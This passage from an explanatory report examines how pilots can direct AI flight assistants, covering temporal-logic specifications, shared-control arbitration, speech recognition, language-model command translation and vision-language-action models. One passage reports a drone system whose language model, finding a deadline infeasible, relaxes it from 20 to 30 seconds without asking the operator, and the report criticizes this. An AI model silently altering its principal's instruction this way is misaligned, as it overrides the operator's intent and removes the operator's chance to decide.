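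For some formulas, no finite record can prove that the instruction was broken or that it was satisfied. Suppose the pilot tells the assistant to return to the route whenever weather forces it off. In LTL this is G(*off route* → F *on route*), where the arrow means "if so, then". An aircraft that has been off its route for three hours has not broken the instruction, because it may still return, and one that has returned has not conclusively satisfied it, because it may leave again.

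Finite-trace LTL evaluates the whole flight once it is over, so an instruction to return to the route is satisfied if the aircraft is on its route at the last moment, even after three hours away from it. STL is a more useful fix because the pilot can add a time limit, such as ten minutes. A monitor can then report a failure while the pilot can still do something about it.

### How well people read and write formulas

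Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. Both groups found it harder to write formulas than to read them:

| Group | Errors translating LTL into English (%) | Errors translating English into LTL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23 | 47 |
| 29 researchers | 15 | 28 |
| 11 students in a later year | 24 | 47 |

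Half of the students in the larger group and nine of the 11 in the smaller one mistook strong until for weak until. The most common writing error was leaving out "always". A pilot who entered *above* with no operator would restrict only the present moment, so the aircraft could descend immediately afterwards.

Some people also added an operator that did not belong. In the descent, (G *above*) U *past* forbids the aircraft from going below 8,000 ft for the rest of the flight unless it is already past the ridge, so it could never land near sea level. The mistaken formula looks like a more emphatic version of the right one.

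Pilots would probably use a menu or speak, and software would write the formula. Someone must still check that the formula is right, and Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found that people do this badly. They showed 62 people STL rules for a simulated game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. On average, participants chose the right one of three possible answers 45 percent of the time. Experience with formal methods helped somewhat, but replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference.

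Participants tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. A pilot who made the same mistake would accept a formula that permits the descent they wanted to prevent. The participants were not pilots and the rules were not about flying, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a pilot reading a formula back. *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) followed up by testing whether active learning, a teaching method, would help.

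People may find it easier to judge examples than formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that keeps a large set of candidate formulas and asks the user about a sequence of events that some of them allow and others rule out. After each answer, the program discards every candidate that does not fit it.

For the descent, such a program could draw a path that crosses the ridge at 8,500 ft and comes back over it at 7,000 ft, then ask whether the pilot would allow it. A "no" would rule out both kinds of until and leave G(*past* or *above*). Designers could ask pilots these questions while developing the assistant and build the answers into its menus, so that pilots don't have to answer them during a descent.

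## Who has control when pilot and learned controller both act?

When the pilot moves the stick while a learned controller is also flying, the aircraft receives two sets of commands for the same control surfaces. A formula can limit what the controller does, but it does not settle which commands the aircraft follows. Arbitration is the rule for combining the commands or choosing between them. Research on such systems is called shared autonomy, and most of its experiments have used video games, small drones and robot arms.

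### Four ways to share the controls

Suppose a hill four miles ahead is two nautical miles wide and rises above the aircraft's altitude. A 20-degree turn in either direction would avoid it, but the pilot turns left and the controller turns right.

| Form of arbitration | Rule | At the hill |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Either the pilot or the controller has full control | The aircraft makes one turn or the other |
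| Weighted blending | The aircraft follows a weighted average of the two commands | With equal weights, it flies straight ahead |
| Force feedback | Both push on the same stick, and the aircraft follows the stick | The pilot feels a pull to the right and can push against it |
| Veto | The controller flies, and the pilot can block an action | The pilot stops the right turn but has not asked for the left one |

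*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching as a special case of blending in which one side has all the weight. A conventional autopilot's disconnect button is a switch of this kind.

### The horse and the rider

Many designs that give the pilot and the machine varying shares of control resemble an idea from NASA. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) compares a cyclist and a mounted policeman in a crowded park. The cyclist has to stop to read a map, but the policeman can look away because the horse avoids trees and people by itself, and he can feel through the reins and saddle what it is doing. The rider can direct the horse closely with a tight rein or let it pick its own path with a loose one.

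For a vehicle, Flemisch and colleagues suggest starting with a motorized sidestick that pushes back against the pilot's hand. They point out that the sidesticks on some airliners, such as Airbus models, are spring-loaded and give pilots feedback only about their own inputs. With a motorized stick, a pilot could feel the controller begin a right turn and could take the lead by gripping it firmly.

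The paper leaves open whether loose rein and tight rein should be separate modes or two ends of a continuous range. It also considers a "teeter-totter" design, which would make it difficult for the person and the machine to contribute equally. The paper sketches a design idea without testing it, and warns that even horses require training and vigilance.

### How two safe turns become a collision

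Weighted blending uses the same formula as the Guardrails filter, with the learned controller in place of the backup maneuver. The controller's command has weight λ, and the pilot's has weight 1 − λ. With left turns counted as positive, the pilot's command at the hill is +20 degrees and the controller's is −20. The aircraft must be at least 1 mile to one side by the time it reaches the hill.

| Controller's weight λ | Resulting turn | Distance to the side after 4 miles (nautical miles) | Result |
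|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20° left | 1.46 | Clears the hill |
| 0.1 | 16° left | 1.15 | Clears the hill |
| 0.3 | 8° left | 0.56 | Hits the hill |
| 0.5 | Straight ahead | 0 | Hits the hill |
| 0.9 | 16° right | 1.15 | Clears the hill |

Any weight between about 0.15 and 0.85 leads into the hill. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues that this is a basic flaw of linear blending, because the method assumes that the operator and the machine each have only one possible future. Trautman's alternative considers several possible paths for each and looks for the most probable combination. In this case, it could find that the controller also has a good path to the left. Trautman supports the argument with theorems and illustrations, but was also promoting this rival method.

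Another proposal, in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016), uses random choice to avoid the strange results of blending "up" and "down" with equal weight. At the hill, the system would pick left or right at random. But it would have to keep its first choice, because the turns would tend to cancel out if it chose again every second.

Blending two commands is dangerous when the commands in between are worse than either original. Guardrails did not have this problem on the X-62A, because the commands between the pilot's push and the backup's pull made the aircraft fly roughly level, which was safe.

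The pilot can counteract the controller by commanding a sharper turn than they want. With equal weights and the controller commanding 20 degrees right, the pilot would have to command 60 degrees left to get a left turn of 20, since half of 60 minus half of 20 is 20. But if the controller then stopped contributing, the aircraft would suddenly receive the full 60-degree command.

### Guessing what the pilot wants

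A controller that knew the pilot's goal would not work against the pilot. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes assistance as two steps. The robot predicts the user's goal, then arbitrates between the user's input and its own way of achieving that goal. The paper's user study indicated that the arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

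To see how such confidence can build up, suppose an assistant starts with a 70 percent probability that the pilot is flying to the original airport and a 30 percent probability that the destination is another airport to the left. In its model, a pilot flying to the left airport is four times as likely to steer left at any moment as one flying to the original. By Bayes' rule, each left input multiplies the odds of the left airport by four. Its probability rises to 63 percent after one input, 87 percent after two and 96 percent after three.

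But the pilot may only be going around the hill. The assistant's confidence in the wrong airport grows as the detour continues, and a blend based on confidence gives the assistant's commands more weight. Some designs cap that weight. Even at a cap of 0.5, if the assistant commands 20 degrees left toward the wrong airport, the pilot has to command 20 degrees right to fly straight.

*GUIDER* (2026) describes a safeguard by Zurek and colleagues, in which the robot returns control when the user's actions fit none of the goals it knows. This would help if the pilot flew toward neither airport, but not here, because a left turn fits the wrong airport. Displaying the airport the assistant has inferred would let the pilot correct it directly instead of using the stick to counteract the assistant.

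Researchers are also studying when authority should shift. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) adjusts authority gradually from the start of a task and responds when the operator's intent changes. One comparison method moves from full assistance to full human control according to how close the robot is to its goal. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) cites a reaching and grasping study in which efficiency rose when authority depended on skill, with novices receiving more assistance and experts more manual control.

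### A good action close to the pilot's

An assistant can also help without naming a goal or averaging anything. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to estimate the future reward of each available action, given the situation and the user's input. Their assistant, which they call a copilot, discards the actions that score too low and carries out whichever of the rest is closest to what the user did. A setting α determines how much worse than the best an action may be:

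$$Q'(s,a) \ge (1-\alpha)\,Q'(s,a^*)$$

Here *a*\* is the best action, and *Q*′ is an action's estimated reward above that of the worst action. Suppose the pilot commands a left turn around the hill, and the right turn scores 10, the left turn 9 and flying straight 0. With α = 0.2, an action needs at least 8, so only the two turns qualify and the aircraft turns left as commanded. With α = 0.05, an action needs at least 9.5, so only the right turn qualifies and the aircraft turns right against the pilot's command.

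Reddy and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot could not see the flags, so it depended on the player for the landing location. Twelve people each played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot, in a version of the game with sturdier landing legs. All twelve landed successfully more often and crashed less with the copilot than alone. The teams also landed successfully more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often than it did. Players found that the copilot was somewhat inconsistent and stabilized the spacecraft too aggressively, at the expense of slowing its descent.

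Four people then flew a real quadrotor, which they had to land on a pad with its camera facing a particular object. They did much better with the copilot's help, although Reddy and colleagues call this evidence "mainly anecdotal". When the person pressed a key, α was 1, which makes every action acceptable, so the drone did exactly what the person commanded. Otherwise α was 0, and the drone took the copilot's highest-rated action. Control in effect switched between person and copilot, and people used this to divide the work, pointing the camera first and then letting the copilot fly to the pad.

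A later learned assistant also had to work out which of nine platforms a drone pilot was aiming for. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), 28 people landed successfully 51.4 percent of the time without the assistant and 98.2 percent with it. The paper identifies how the assistant can communicate its intent to the pilot as a remaining problem, which matters for pilots trying to direct it.

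### Diffusion-based assistants

Many recent assistants use diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. A diffusion network learns to remove random noise from examples, here recorded expert actions. Yoneda and colleagues (2023) built a copilot that adds noise to the user's command and then removes it, which moves the command toward something an expert might do. Adding more noise preserves less of the original command.

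This can avoid the averaging problem. If experts have gone around the hill on both sides and never over it, the network should produce a left or a right turn. But it may not turn toward the side the pilot chose, since the noise can change a command from one kind of expert behavior to another. It may also steer the pilot away from a sensible maneuver that isn't in the recordings.

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) kept a diffusion copilot of this kind but restricted when it could act. The system replaces the person's action only if the copilot's action has a higher estimated value for every possible goal. At the hill, it would leave a left turn alone if it made sense for even one airport, but would step in if the pilot flew straight at the hill. People who tried it in Lunar Lander reported more autonomy and preferred it both to playing alone and to a copilot that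 was always active. The protection depends on which goals the designers considered. If the pilot's goal isn't among them, the copilot could override a good turn because it looks bad for all the goals they did consider.

Removing noise in many small steps takes time. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to do it in one step, which cut computation time in Lunar Lander from 10–19 milliseconds to 1–2 milliseconds. It tested the method with simulated pilots, each with a different fault. The table gives the share of successful landings.

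| Simulated pilot's fault | Alone (%) | Older diffusion copilot (%) | One-step copilot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier commands | 40 | 76 | 88 |
| Gives some commands at random | 26 | 56 | 85 |
| Adds a random error to every command | 17 | 74 | 94 |
| Gives the right commands too weakly | 75 | 93 | 80 |

The new copilot did best with three of the pilots but worse than the older one with the pilot whose commands were too weak. The pilot with random errors never crashed alone but crashed about 10 percent of the time with the older copilot's help. For an airliner, the gain in speed would matter less than these differences, because an aircraft at 240 knots travels only about 8 ft in 19 milliseconds.

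Results from 2026 come mainly from people operating robot arms. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), a learned copilot that adds corrections to the operator's movements raised success rates and speed on three assembly tasks. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports that 11 of 12 users preferred an assistant that inferred their goals, while the twelfth preferred to control the robot directly. *SAPS* (2026) cites a study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some also preferred to keep control, even if it lowered performance.

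### Air-Guardian and the pilot's gaze

Air-Guardian, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), decides who should fly by comparing where the pilot is looking with what its own network is using. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, trained the network to imitate expert flights. For each image, an algorithm calculates how strongly each pixel influences the network's output. The system takes the weighted center of the resulting map:

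$$d_c = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the position of a pixel and *w*<sub>i</sub> its influence. An eye tracker measures where the pilot is looking. If the two points are close together, the pilot flies, and if they are further apart than a set threshold, the guardian takes over. (The paper's printed formula has this comparison the wrong way round, but its text is clear.) The mathematics allows blending, but in the simulator tests control switched completely.

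Six people without training in the task flew a simulated fixed-wing aircraft through a canyon, ten times with the guardian and ten times without. They collided on 46 percent of flights without the guardian and 23 percent of flights with it, a statistically significant difference. Yin and colleagues chose untrained people because the guardian, with its limited training, did not fly better than a professional.

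Six people also flew a real quadrotor toward a red camping chair, eight times with the guardian and eight times without it. With the guardian, the average maximum speed fell from 1.56 to 1.10, and the average maximum distance from the direct path fell from 1.03 to 0.86. In this comparison, the "pilot's attention" came from a network that imitated a pilot, not from an eye tracker. MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* reports that the guardian lowered the risk level in field tests, but the paper's risk figures come from the simulator.

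The guardian helped these novices, but the paper does not report how well it flew alone. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit came from comparing attention and how much from letting a better-trained network fly part of the time.

The rule has a more serious weakness as a way to direct an aircraft. A pilot who looks at the other airport, or at traffic the network has missed, may be about to give a useful instruction just as the guardian would take control. The guardian can also fail to intervene when it should. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not check the pilot's control inputs when the pilot and the network attend to the same place. The pilot also cannot see the threshold. MIT News reports feedback that an indicator such as a bar might show more intuitively when the guardian has taken over.

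### How long does the pilot have to take over?

Automation can hand over control almost instantly. In an automated highway example from Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, the system shows a short message and control passes to the driver as soon as they use the pedals and steering. A pilot needs longer to take over, because they have to notice the problem, work out what the automation is doing, decide what to do and then move the controls.

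The aircraft, turning at 240 knots with a 30-degree bank, needs about 8,400 ft of forward distance to move one mile sideways. If equal blending holds it straight toward the hill from four miles out, the pilot has about 39 seconds to recognize this and take over. From two miles out, the pilot has about 9 seconds, including the time needed to roll into the turn.

Whether 9 seconds is enough depends on what the pilot was doing. Flemisch and Adams' team argue that pilots who only supervise, without physically taking part in flying, are badly prepared to recognize a problem or intervene. The FAA found that busy crews can miss a mode change on the display, which suggests that noticing alone may take much of the time. Yin and colleagues measured collisions, speed and distance from the path, but not how quickly people resumed control. Designers of a cockpit assistant would need to measure this delay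 with pilots who are busy with something else, such as a radio call, when the disagreement begins, because testing pilots who are waiting for the handover would give times that are too short.

Fast reactions can also be harmful. Trautman describes a distracted driver who looks up, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. A system that gives the driver full control at the first touch carries out the jerk. Designers can add a guard that ignores unsafe inputs, but then the system may ignore a person who has information it lacks. In another of Trautman's examples, a robot's operator hears an elevator arriving and knows the crowd ahead is about to clear, but the guard detects only a blocked path and steers the robot away.

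### Switching or blending?

Switching is easier to understand and test than blending. Only one source of commands is active at a time, so engineers can check the pilot's control, the controller's and the transfers between them. With a blend, they also have to test the intermediate weights, which may depend on a guess about the pilot's intentions. Several of the better results with people, including those of Air-Guardian, McMahan and colleagues and the quadrotor test by Reddy and colleagues, came from switching systems. Switching also suits instructions that lose their meaning when averaged. If the pilot sets a minimum of 8,000 ft and the controller selects 7,000 ft, the average of 7,500 ft breaks the pilot's limit.

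Blending, by contrast, lets the pilot nudge the aircraft while the controller keeps flying, which is closer to the fluent redirection that Christoffersen and Woods called for. It also avoids an abrupt handover and, especially with force feedback, keeps the pilot physically involved. These advantages are greatest for small corrections on which the pilot and controller roughly agree, such as a slightly gentler bank in the same direction.

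A design could switch between whole maneuvers, so that the pilot's left turn replaces the controller's right turn, and blend the commands only to smooth the change. If the weight moved from the controller to the pilot over two seconds, the aircraft would fly about 800 ft during the transition. Four miles from the hill, that distance would hardly matter. Close to the hill, the pilot would need the full turn at once and would have to accept the jolt of an abrupt switch.

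## Can a pilot direct an aircraft by speaking to it?

A pilot who turns left by hand shows the controller which way to go, but not why or when to stop. By speaking, the pilot can add both without taking a hand off the controls. Eurofighter Typhoon pilots already use a limited form of voice control. The aircraft recognizes a fixed vocabulary, which each pilot first records in their own voice. Pilots use it for tasks such as changing a radio frequency, but they release weapons and lower the landing gear with physical controls.

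In a fixed vocabulary, each phrase has one meaning, much like a button on a panel. Engineers can test the phrases one at a time, but the pilot can't ask for anything that isn't on the list. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, could let pilots speak freely, but they can also misinterpret instructions.

### From a sentence to a maneuver

A spoken instruction goes through several stages before the aircraft follows it. The table traces "stay above eight thousand until past the ridge".

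| Stage | What the system does | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Turns the sound into words | Writes "nine thousand" |
| Interpretation | Works out what the words refer to | Picks the wrong ridge |
| Translation | Writes a command or a formula | Leaves out "until past the ridge" |
| Feasibility check | Calculates whether the aircraft can comply | Uses old wind data |
| Readback | Repeats the instruction for the pilot to check | Repeats the words instead of the command it wrote |
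| Execution | Flies the aircraft accordingly | Produces the same flight as without the instruction |

If an error occurs in one of the first three stages, the aircraft can follow its command perfectly and still not do what the pilot asked.

### How accurate is speech recognition?

Researchers usually measure recognition by the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of words the software replaced, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it added and *N* the number the speaker said. The pilot's instruction has eight words. If the software writes "nine" for "eight", the rate is 12.5 percent and the floor is 1,000 ft too high. If it adds "uh" and writes "a ridge" for "the ridge", the rate is 25 percent, but the meaning is the same.

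The first two results below are from van Doorn and colleagues, who adapted OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper to aviation in 2024. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a simulator for training air traffic controllers, cites them. The third is from *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025), in which Nareddy, Ternus and Niebling of the German Aerospace Center adapted Whisper to pilots talking in a cockpit simulator and in interviews. The calculation in the last column treats errors as independent from word to word.

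| Recordings | Word error rate (%) | Eight-word instructions with at least one error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech from controller simulations | 1.19 | 9 |
| Real air traffic radio | 16.74 | 77 |
| Pilots in a simulator and in interviews | 26.26 | 91 |

The error rate on the simulator and interview recordings started at 68 percent. Further training alone reduced it to 56 percent. Standardizing the text, for example by treating "take-off" and "takeoff" as the same word, reduced it to 52 percent alone and to 26 percent when combined with further training. Nareddy and colleagues consider even 26 percent unsuitable for reliable deployment. But their pilots were mixing German and English in conversation. A pilot giving short commands in standard phrases would probably get better results.

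Software can also identify a pilot's general intention from a poor transcript. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) reports high accuracy in labeling pilots' intentions despite relatively large word error rates. But if an assistant detects only that a pilot wants to stay high, it still needs the specific altitude.

### Getting every part of an instruction right

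A language model can get the details wrong even with a perfect transcript. Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, gave 11 models clean transcripts of 1,000 ground-control transmissions at Singapore's Changi Airport. GPT-5.1 did best on the strictest measure, identifying the action and every critical detail correctly in 42 percent of cases.

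They also tested the whole process from sound to meaning, combining each of five general-purpose speech recognizers with an older language model, GPT-4o-mini. No combination got any transmission fully right. But GPT-4o-mini had managed only 16 percent with clean transcripts, so the test does not show what a current model with adapted speech recognition could do.

Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, tested language models on 500 transcribed transmissions from the US and Europe. GPT-5.4 got 44 percent fully right when given only a description of the task, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 61 percent with added rules and examples. The models were especially weak at extracting conditions such as "after passing RIVER", without which an instruction to climb after a waypoint becomes an instruction to climb now. Four models extracted an average of 19 percent of these conditions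 exactly from the task description alone, and 54 percent with the rules and examples.

Both tests score strictly. A model can lose credit for attaching a correct heading to the wrong phrase, so some of these failures would be harmless in flight. Newer models would probably also do better. Even so, an instruction with several parts is harder to get right than any one of them. The pilot's instruction has four: the limit is a floor and not a ceiling, it is at 8,000 ft, it ends at some point, and that point is the ridge. If software gets each part right 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

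$$0.98^4 \approx 0.92$$

so about 7.8 percent of instructions contain an error. If the pilot catches nine errors in ten when the system reads the instruction back, about 0.8 percent are still wrong. At ten spoken instructions per flight, that is one uncorrected error about every 13 flights. To reduce it to one instruction in 1,000 with the same readback, the software would have to get each part right about 99.75 percent of the time.

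Errors may cluster in noisy moments instead of occurring independently. Fewer instructions would then contain an error, but the pilot may also be too busy at those moments to check the readback.

### What should the system read back?

An air traffic controller gives an instruction by radio, the pilot reads it back, the controller listens for mistakes, and the pilot then carries it out. *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on a testbed for cockpit assistants, describes this procedure. If a pilot gave a spoken instruction to a flight assistant, the software would read it back and the pilot would listen for mistakes.

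Reading back an instruction correctly doesn't prove that the listener understood it. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 runway collision at Tokyo's Haneda Airport, where a crew read back the controller's words correctly but mistook its place in the departure order for clearance to enter the runway.

An assistant should therefore generate its readback from the command it is about to follow, not from the transcript. If it has dropped the condition, it would then say "floor 8,000 feet, no end point", and the pilot could hear the mistake. A fixed template is safer for phrasing the readback than a second language model, which could produce a fluent sentence that doesn't match the command.

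Pilots might catch fewer than the assumed nine errors in ten, and software could provide a second check. Deng and colleagues built a monitor for radio readbacks that, on partly synthetic data, classified 91 percent of exchanges correctly and corrected 97 percent of faulty readbacks. The 91 percent covers both correct and faulty readbacks, so it is not the share of errors caught.

In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang and colleagues also asked models whether 1,000 readbacks were correct. Of these, 700 contained errors, so a program that rejected every readback would have scored 70 percent. Models that received only a description of the task scored 71 to 79 percent. With added rules and examples, four models scored 76 to 90 percent. Three small models that the team trained for the task scored 93 to 95 percent. In a cockpit, a similar model could compare the pilot's words with the assistant's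 command, but if it used the same faulty transcript as the assistant, it would miss the resulting mistake.

### A language model that fills in commands

In one architecture, the language model only translates the pilot's words into a command for a conventional autopilot or a temporal logic formula for a planner. Software that engineers can verify separately then flies the aircraft.

*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes a system of this kind for drones. Ping, Ding and colleagues trained a small language model on 20,000 pairs of instructions and formulas, then tested it on 4,000 more from the same dataset. The model produced exactly the right formula for 98 percent of them, compared with 45 percent before this training. About 80 formulas were still wrong, and instructions from outside the dataset could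 be harder.

A planner then searches for a flight that satisfies the formula and stays within the drone's limits on speed and acceleration. In an outdoor test, the operator asked a drone to search three areas within 60 seconds while avoiding all no-fly zones, and it did. The translation and planning ran on computers on the ground.

The planner can also detect when an instruction is impossible. In one simulation, the drone had to reach a goal within 20 seconds, but an obstacle made that deadline impossible to meet. The planner identified the conflict, the language model selected the deadline to relax instead of the goal, and the planner extended the deadline to 30 seconds. The system never relaxes obstacle avoidance or no-fly zones.

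The system correctly found that it could not comply, but then changed the instruction on its own. A cockpit assistant should instead say "unable 20 seconds, can do 30" and let the pilot choose, because the deadline may be the reason for the instruction.

In a simpler version, the language model chooses from a short list of commands. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) describes a system in which the model could send only "Turn" and "Move", with values in a set range, to the widely used drone autopilot PX4. Missions tended to succeed more often with models that produced more valid commands. A program can easily reject an invalid command, but a validity check would not catch "turn right 30 degrees" when the pilot said left.

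*PilotBench* (2026) gives a reason not to have the language model fly the aircraft itself. It tested 41 language models on predicting an aircraft's next position and attitude from its recent path. One model followed the required format but gave valid values only 0.7 percent of the time. The paper suggests using language models for intent and specialized software for the physics.

In this architecture, the pilot can ask only for what the commands or formulas can express. A request for a smoother ride, for example, still needs a controller with an input for comfort.

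### From words directly to control

The other architecture uses a vision-language-action model, like those that controlled the robot arms in the earlier tests. A pilot could in principle say "go around the left side of that cloud" without anyone having written a command for clouds. *UAV-Flow++* (2026) lists several such models for drones, including RaceVLA and CognitiveDrone, which output velocity commands.

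Drone results improved quickly in 2026 but vary greatly between tests. *WorldVLN* (2026) reports 79 percent success on short maneuvers when instructions use fixed wording and 78 percent when they use free wording. On a different set of 521 test flights, the same system reached the goal in 45 percent. The system in *Fly as Instructed* (2026) reached it in 84 percent of those flights and stopped correctly in 77 percent.

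Outdoor flights are harder. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) reports 100 trials in which an operator entered an instruction naming one or two landmarks and did not intervene or change the instruction during the flight. The drone visited the landmarks in order and stopped near the right one in 48 percent of trials, without any training on real flights. The trials do not test whether someone could redirect the drone during a flight.

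*ImagineUAV* (2026) describes a design between the two architectures. One network generates video of what the drone's camera should see if it follows the instruction, a second network turns the video into a path, and a planner adjusts the path to what the drone can fly. The drone completed 13 of 20 real flights, compared with 9 of 20 without the planner, a difference that could be due to chance. Unlike a model that outputs only movements, this design produces an intermediate path that a display could show the pilot before the aircraft follows it.

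### Do these models use the instruction?

The most careful tests of this question used robot arms, not aircraft. Some models in the earlier tests kept reaching for a familiar object even when the instruction named a different one. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined why models could seem to handle reworded instructions well. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, succeeded 82 percent of the time after rewording, down from 97 percent.

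With blank instructions, the model's success rate hardly changed on one set of tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to fetch the original object. A model that ignores language will pass a test that only rewords the instruction, so a test must change the target to show whether the model follows the words.

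*When Vision Overrides Language* measured both effects on three models. The first two columns give results for the standard tasks, and the last two give results for new instructions that could be carried out in the same scenes.

| Model | Success with instruction (%) | Success with no instruction (%) | Did the new task (%) | Did the old task instead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 69 | 0.4 | 79 |
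| π0 | 94 | 19 | 10 | 45 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 52 | 13 | 61 |

Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so lack of skill explains part of the failure, but not why the arms so often completed the old task. When the researchers removed the old task's object from one set of scenes, average success on the new tasks rose from 20 to 40 percent. Their best fix raised π0.5's success rate on all the new tasks from 13 to 22 percent.

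*APT* explains the problem with a bound from information theory:

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side measures how much the instruction ℓ adds to what the image *v* already shows about the right action *a*. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If the training flights over a ridge are split evenly between two airports, that uncertainty is 1 bit. If 95 percent go to the same airport, it is 0.29 bits, so training does little to make the network use the instruction. Robot training data may be even less varied. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than 2 percent of the instructions were linguistically unique.

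Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen since 2025. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5 at 85 percent across all the benchmark's changes, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scored 84 percent on reworded instructions. *RoboSeed* notes that its results do not show that the model understands all language variations. The benchmark's overall score also shows little about how well a model can be directed, since π0.5 followed only 13 percent of the new instructions in the other test.

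A drone's training data can vary the instruction more than these robot datasets did. *ImagineUAV* replaced its video network with one that did not use the instruction, and success fell from 71 to 40 percent. The replacement also lacked some training on flight, so losing the instruction may not account for the whole drop.

### "Keep it high for now"

So far, each instruction has had one right answer. Suppose instead that the aircraft is level at 12,000 ft, 40 nautical miles from the runway and 25 from the ridge, and the pilot says "keep it high for now". The assistant has recognized every word correctly, but neither "high" nor "for now" has a definite value. Three readings are plausible:

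| Reading | Altitude over the ridge (ft) | Descent needed after the ridge (ft per nautical mile) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 12,000 ft until the pilot says otherwise | 12,000 | 800 |
| Stay above 8,000 ft until past the ridge | 8,000 or more | At least 530 |
| Start a normal three-degree descent as late as possible | About 4,800 | 320 |

The third reading is a reasonable way to stay high and save fuel, but it takes the aircraft more than 3,000 ft below the minimum altitude the pilot may have intended. Under the first reading, the aircraft ends up too high to land normally if the pilot forgets about the instruction.

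The assistant can wait before choosing, because holding 12,000 ft fits all three readings until the normal descent would have to begin, about 35 seconds later at 240 knots. It can tell the pilot it is holding and ask, "8,000 or above until the ridge?" If the pilot accepts the steeper descent of 530 ft per mile, the aircraft can stay at 12,000 ft for about four minutes before starting down. A display could count down that time, so that "for now" would have an end even if the pilot was too busy to answer.

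An assistant that writes formulas could produce one for each reading of an instruction, have the planner compare the resulting flights, and ask the pilot only if the flights differ in a way that matters. A model that maps words directly to control would settle on some mixture of readings inside the network, and the pilot would discover how it had interpreted the instruction only when the aircraft began to descend. Common tests give no credit for asking for clarification. Ping and colleagues, for example, counted a translation as correct only if it matched a single reference formula, so a question would have counted as an error.

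### What companies are building

Most products announced by late 2026 either advise the pilot or are still in development. Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI helps crews organize information, compare options and identify uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists, from 50 entries, in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." A misunderstood question to such a system could produce bad advice, but the advice would affect the flight only if the crew acted on it.

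Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026. According to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*, an Airbus specialist named documentation and pilot assistance as the first applications. Pilot assistance could range from looking up a procedure to entering a route, which pose very different risks.

SyberJet plans to include an AI assistant called SyberPilot in its next light jets, alongside an autopilot and autothrottle. *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the company plans to start flight tests of the new flight deck in 2027 and certify the first aircraft in 2032. One of its test pilots mentioned better handling of the text messages that controllers and pilots exchange. Text would avoid speech recognition errors, but software could still misread a condition in a message.

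Of the four companies, Boston-based Merlin comes closest to offering a system that acts. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) describes its Merlin Pilot as offering virtual safety-pilot assistance, with autonomous flight as a future capability. These accounts describe products and plans. To show that a pilot could direct one of these systems by voice, a company would have to publish how often the aircraft did what the pilot said, including when the pilot changed the instruction partway through.

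## What have AI-flown X-62A flights shown about human direction?

Since December 2022, learned agents have flown the X-62A, the modified F-16 fighter jet on which a human pilot tested the Guardrails filter. The agents have fought practice dogfights, evaded missiles in training scenarios and intercepted another aircraft. The military and its contractors have published a fair amount about how the agents flew, but much less about what a person on board could tell them to do.

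### The pilot as battle manager

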